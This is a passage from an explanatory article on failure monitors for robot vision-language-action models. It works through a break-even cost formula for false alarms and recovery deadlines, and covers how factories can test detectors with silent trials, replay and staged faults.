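- **Recover:** the arm freezes, lowers and opens its gripper if it was closed, backs away and settles. The model then resumes. This fixed script takes 20 or 30 steps.

A third response, stopping and starting the task again, needs no branches because its cost follows from a formula.

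Each restart, called a branch, added small random errors to the arm's movements, so branches from the same state could end differently. The researchers ran four branches for each combination of state and response, and 16 where the result was close. The study had 1,562 original runs, 262 of which failed, and 128,340 branches.

The comparison is valid only if a restored run reproduces the original. In 3,000 checks, the replayed joint movements matched the recorded ones exactly. Another check, without random errors, found a mismatch in the simulated sensor data, and the researchers reran the affected branches.

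### The last recoverable moment

The last recoverable moment is the latest saved state from which at least one available response still has a high enough chance of finishing the task in the time left. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues mainly require a 50% chance, estimated cautiously, so three successes in four branches are enough but two are not.

OpenVLA-OFT failed in 66 of 481 runs on LIBERO-Plus. If the model continued, only 14 of those failures contained any recoverable state, and the last recoverable state came at a median of step 44. With the recovery script, 33 failures contained a recoverable state, and the last one came at a median of step 64. For the 13 failures that were recoverable both ways, the script moved the last recoverable state later by a median of 40 steps.

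The same script did not help everywhere. For π<sub>0.5</sub>, 25 of 55 failures were recoverable under either response. When the researchers handicapped OpenVLA-OFT with larger movement errors, the script reduced the number of recoverable failures from 50 of 51 to 43 in one condition and from 51 of 87 to 41 in another. Whether an alarm comes in time can therefore depend on the response that follows it.

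The deadline also affects the result. Giving π<sub>0.5</sub> a fresh time allowance after the restart, instead of the time left in the original run, changed the result for 29 of its 55 failures.

When the model simply continued, every monitor raised more than half of its alarms after the last recoverable moment. That moment often comes early in a run, and alarms at random times also came too late in about 73% of OpenVLA-OFT's recoverable failures. A monitor's timing score is hard to interpret without a comparison to random alarms.

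### The break-even false-alarm rate

Even a recoverable run may not be worth interrupting. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues assign a cost of 1 to a reset and 0.1 to a typical successful run. OpenVLA-OFT's median successful run takes 97 steps, so the cost per step is *c* = 0.1/97, about 0.00103.

A failed run lasts *T*<sub>f</sub> steps, after which the robot needs a reset and another attempt. Stopping the run at step *t*<sub>f</sub> leads to the same reset and the same new attempt, so the alarm saves only the remaining steps:

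*C*<sub>miss</sub> = *c*(*T*<sub>f</sub> − *t*<sub>f</sub>).

A false alarm at step *t*<sub>s</sub> interrupts a run that would have succeeded at step *T*<sub>s</sub>. The robot saves the steps in between, but it has to reset and complete the task from the beginning. Let *C*<sub>0</sub> be the average cost of completing the task without a monitor, including any failed attempts. Then

*C*<sub>FA</sub> = 1 + *C*<sub>0</sub> − *c*(*T*<sub>s</sub> − *t*<sub>s</sub>).

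(Using *C*<sub>0</sub> for the new attempt is exact at break-even, where the task costs the same with or without the monitor.) With *p* for the share of runs that fail, *D* for the detection rate and *F* for the false-alarm rate per successful run, the monitor breaks even when *pDC*<sub>miss</sub> = (1 − *p*)*FC*<sub>FA</sub>. The highest affordable false-alarm rate is therefore

*F*\* = (*p*/(1 − *p*)) × *DC*<sub>miss</sub>/*C*<sub>FA</sub>.

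The table applies this to a simple monitor that raises an alarm when the arm has hardly moved for some time.

| | OpenVLA-OFT | π<sub>0.5</sub> |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that fail, *p* | 13.72% | 11.43% |
| Failures detected, *D* | 87.9% | 51.9% |
| Length of a failed run, *T*<sub>f</sub> | 220 steps | 220 steps |
| Average alarm in a failed run, *t*<sub>f</sub> | step 133.0 | step 129.3 |
| Natural length of falsely stopped runs, *T*<sub>s</sub> | 116.0 steps | 128.9 steps |
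| Average false alarm, *t*<sub>s</sub> | step 61.9 | step 62.7 |
| Cost without a monitor, *C*<sub>0</sub> | 0.2972 | 0.2551 |
| **Affordable false-alarm rate, *F*\*** | **1.01%** | **0.45%** |
| **Actual false-alarm rate, *F*** | **7.25%** | **7.04%** |

For OpenVLA-OFT, each detected failure saves 87 steps, or the equivalent of 0.090 resets, and each false alarm adds 1 + 0.297 − 0.056 = 1.241 resets. The break-even false-alarm rate is therefore 0.159 × 0.879 × 0.090/1.241, or about 1%. The monitor's actual rate is seven times that, so acting on its alarms raises the average needed to complete a task from the equivalent of 0.297 resets to 0.381.

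A missed failure here costs only 0.07 times as much as a false alarm, compared with 100 times as much in the screwdriving cell. Improving the detector can do little to change this ratio. Even if the detector recognised every failure at step zero, acting on its alarms would be worthwhile only if it raised false alarms on no more than 2.8–3.3% of successful runs with OpenVLA-OFT and 2.0–2.4% with π<sub>0.5</sub>. If only 0.2% of runs failed, as in the screwdriving cell, this limit would be about 0.04%.

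The base case assumes that a reset costs ten times as much as a normal run. The monitor still loses money if a reset costs only twice as much. By the same formula, the monitor would break even if a reset cost about 0.8 times as much as a normal run, which is possible for a robot that only has to put a part down and pick it up again.

### Good detection scores, no savings

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues repeated the comparison for 15 combinations of monitor and condition. They judged each combination by five measures of detection or timing, including three versions of the area under the ROC curve. A combination passed on a measure if its 95% confidence interval was clearly better than a reference value, which happened in 61 of 75 cases. None of the 15 combinations passed when the test was whether acting on the alarms cost less than never intervening. The cases overlap, so these counts are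 descriptive and should not be treated as results from 75 independent experiments.

The monitors fell short for different reasons. The one in the table raises alarms so late that stopping saves little. Another, modelled on a published detector called SAFE, uses the robot model's internal signals and ranks failures well. The researchers set its threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate, but the rate averaged 26.5% on new tasks, which added about 0.50 resets to the cost of each completed task. A monitor that compared several of π<sub>0.5</sub>'s proposed actions had a false-alarm rate of 2.3%, low enough for an ideal detector to avoid a loss, but it still showed a small estimated loss.

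A plain timer that stopped every OpenVLA-OFT run still going at step 168 did better than most of the detectors. It added 0.004 resets per completed task, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers also tried choosing each threshold to minimize cost, but five of the eight chosen thresholds produced no alarms on the test data.

Changing the response from a reset to the recovery script helped more, reducing the excess cost by a factor of 3.1 to 13.4 for the same alarms. Even so, in the two main conditions, no monitor had a clearly lower cost than never intervening.

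Acting on alarms helped where failures were frequent. With the handicapped versions of OpenVLA-OFT, the SAFE-style monitor lowered the cost in three of six evaluations. The largest saving was 0.043 resets per completed task, in a condition where 34% of runs failed. (The count of 0 in 15 uses a stricter confidence interval that allows for similarities between versions of the same task.) The benefit does not keep growing with the failure rate, because a fresh attempt also becomes more likely to fail. In the condition where 87 of 150 runs failed, an ideal detector would lower the cost only if its false-alarm rate stayed below about 10%.

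### When a failure also does damage

All 262 failures in the study were timeouts. The robot dropped an object or kept missing it until time ran out, and the only loss was time. But a factory robot that keeps pushing can break a connector or bend a tool. *Failing Gracefully* (2026) describes FailBench, a simulator that measures such consequences by injecting faults into a robot and recording the contact forces that follow, for example when a shoulder joint shuts down and the arm hits the table.

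The break-even formula extends easily to damage. Suppose every failure that runs to its end does damage worth *H* resets, and an alarm prevents all of it. *C*<sub>miss</sub> then rises by *H*. The cost of a fresh attempt rises too, because the robot fails *p*/(1 − *p*) times on average before each success. Setting the savings equal to the cost of false alarms again and solving for *H* gives

*H* = ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (*F* − *F*\*)*C*<sub>FA</sub>/(*D* − *F*),

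where *F*\* and *C*<sub>FA</sub> keep their values from before damage was added. For OpenVLA-OFT, this is 6.29 × 0.0624 × 1.241/0.8065, or about 0.60. The monitor that could afford a false-alarm rate of only 1% therefore breaks even at its actual rate of 7.25% if each failure does damage worth 0.6 of a reset. For π<sub>0.5</sub>, whose monitor detects fewer failures, the figure is about 1.4. If a reset cost 40 euros, 0.6 would be 24 euros, slightly more than one plastic housing in the screwdriving cell.

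So the finding that none of these monitors is worth using applies largely to failures that only waste time. The monitors still might not be worth using in most factories, because the damage a failure must do to justify using them depends heavily on how often runs fail. If 0.2% of runs failed and everything else about OpenVLA-OFT's monitor stayed the same, each failure would have to do damage equivalent to about 47 resets.

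The alarms also have to come before the damage. In failed runs, this monitor raises its alarm at step 133 on average, long after the median last recoverable moment, and by then a dropped part may already be on the floor. If alarms prevented only half the damage, the break-even figure would rise from 0.6 to 1.3 resets. If they prevented less than about 8% of it, the monitor would not be worthwhile however large the damage was.

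The study's prices are assumptions, its tasks are variations on ten basic ones, and only two responses had branches. A plant can put its own figures into the formula but should not expect the percentages above to carry over.

### Deadlines and repairs in related studies

*CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested a response far less disruptive than a reset. Its simulated robot carries out 50 actions at a time, about five seconds of movement, without the planning model checking the scene again. A monitor predicts what the camera should show if the actions are working. When the image differs too much from the prediction, the planning model rewrites the remaining actions. This takes about 0.3 seconds, during which the arm keeps following the old plan.

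An alarm is in time if at least one of the tested repairs could still save the run. The monitor raised an alarm in time in 77.9% of disrupted runs that would otherwise have failed, and it raised false alarms in 4.8% of normal successful runs. A single repair saved only 16.9% of the runs that would otherwise have failed, and it caused 2.8% of those that would have succeeded to fail. At those rates, repairing increases the number of successes if more than 2.8/(16.9 + 2.8), or about one in seven, of the runs with an alarm would otherwise have failed.

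Liu and colleagues also tested whether replanning on alarms worked better than replanning at fixed intervals. The robot completed 31.5% of tasks with alarms and 27.6% with fixed intervals, using about ten calls to the planning model per run in both cases. A factory could use the same comparison to find out whether a detector improves on a routine check every few minutes.

If a run is short and repeatable, tests on a real robot can find the deadline, the latest moment when stopping still prevents the failure. In *PREFAIL*, Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues (2026) had a robot arm carry boxes on a flat tray at its maximum joint speed, so that some slid off. They repeated each failing run with an emergency stop halfway through. If the box stayed on, they stopped later the next time, and if it fell, they stopped earlier. Each repeat halves the remaining interval, so five are enough to locate the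 deadline in a 0.86-second run to within about 0.03 seconds.

They collected 254 runs on the real arm and counted alarms after this deadline as errors. They found that 94% of the alarms were correct and in time. In one demonstration, a run that would have taken 1.2 seconds failed after 0.86. When the predicted risk controlled the speed, the robot finished in 1.3 seconds, whereas moving slowly from the start would have taken at least 1.8. The saving is convincing for one run, but they do not report the average gain or the time lost to unnecessary slowing.

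In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) measured how early alarms come but did not test any response to them. Their score is based on a plot of precision against average detection time, with each run's length scaled to 1. A missed failure counts as detected at time 1, on the assumption that the end of the run reveals it. The score can separate monitors that otherwise look equal. On a real kitchen task, two monitors both ranked failed and successful runs perfectly but scored 0.20 and 0.25, where lower is better. Like the cost model in *RESCUE*, the score treats a missed failure as lost time. It leaves out the consequences of a false alarm, and all 15 combinations that failed Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues' cost test passed on this score.

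### Testing on a machine that cannot go back

A factory can measure most of what the formula needs, even though it cannot return a half-driven screw to its earlier state. It can run the detector and record the alarms without sending them to the controller, while existing safeguards stay on. These records show the false-alarm rate, the time of each alarm and, with later inspection, the faults the detector missed. Ten shifts of the screwdriving cell at setting A would produce about 100 false alarms and 18 detected faults.

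Since the machine keeps running, staff also see the time between each alarm and the damage. If the connector usually breaks before the alarm, stopping faster will not help.

Silent trials are common in software, and two software examples apply equally well to machines. *SECUREVENT* (2026), on security monitoring, recommends comparing silent alarms with incident records before connecting them to graded responses. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a monitor for an AI agent that raised a false alarm on its first silent day because about ten sources legitimately repeated the same star-rating field. The alarm would have recurred daily. After a correction, the monitor ran for 26 days without an alarm. By the 3/*T* rule, the false alarm rate could still be as high as one every nine days, and the trial doesn't show whether the monitor would detect a real problem.

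A silent trial doesn't show whether the response works. Where a fault can harm only the product, a plant could test this by acting on a random half of the alarms and comparing the costs. At setting A, where 15% of alarms are real, a few weeks would probably be enough. Testing the extra alarms at setting B would take longer. They include one real fault every six shifts, and the plant would ignore about half of these, so observing ten ignored faults would take about 125 shifts.

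When the response to an alarm hardly affects what happens next, replaying recorded data is a quicker test. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* used replay to compare rules for slowing and stopping a motor-soldering robot near workers. The two rules described earlier added 9% and 23% to production time. A third, a stop zone that grows around each part of the arm as it speeds up, added 11%. The replay assumes that the workers would have moved the same way if the robot had stopped. The equivalent assumption would be false for a robot pushing on a cable, because stopping changes every later force reading.

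Injecting faults on real equipment comes closest to branching a simulation. Using scrap parts, a plant can set up the same misaligned plug many times and have the robot stop in some trials, retry in others and continue in the rest. *FactoryNet* (Petersen, Jawahar and colleagues, 2026) describes practical ways to create faults on real robot arms. The team damaged screw threads with sandpaper, put eight layers of towels under a robot's base, tied an elastic rope to its tool and delayed the closing of the gripper.

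Staged faults need to include mild cases as well as severe ones. A test of only severe failures would have overstated the performance of Grambow and colleagues' polishing detector, for example. The order of the trials matters too. Petersen and colleagues found that the day and program of a recording partly predicted whether it contained a fault, so a detector can score well by recognising the day. A plant can prevent this by mixing normal and faulty runs within each session.

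Simulated faults are a poor substitute for real ones unless someone has checked them against the real machine. Detectors that Petersen and colleagues trained on an uncalibrated simulator picked up no usable fault signal on either real robot. After they adjusted the simulator to reproduce the motor current for one fault, an unexpected payload, the area under the ROC curve on the real arm rose from 0.61 to between 0.91 and 0.98. The adjustment required real recordings of the fault, and the improvement did not carry over to the other robot. Their simulated dataset also leaves out 5,138 injected faults that had no measurable effect, so a detection rate measured on it would overstate performance in a plant where such faults occur.
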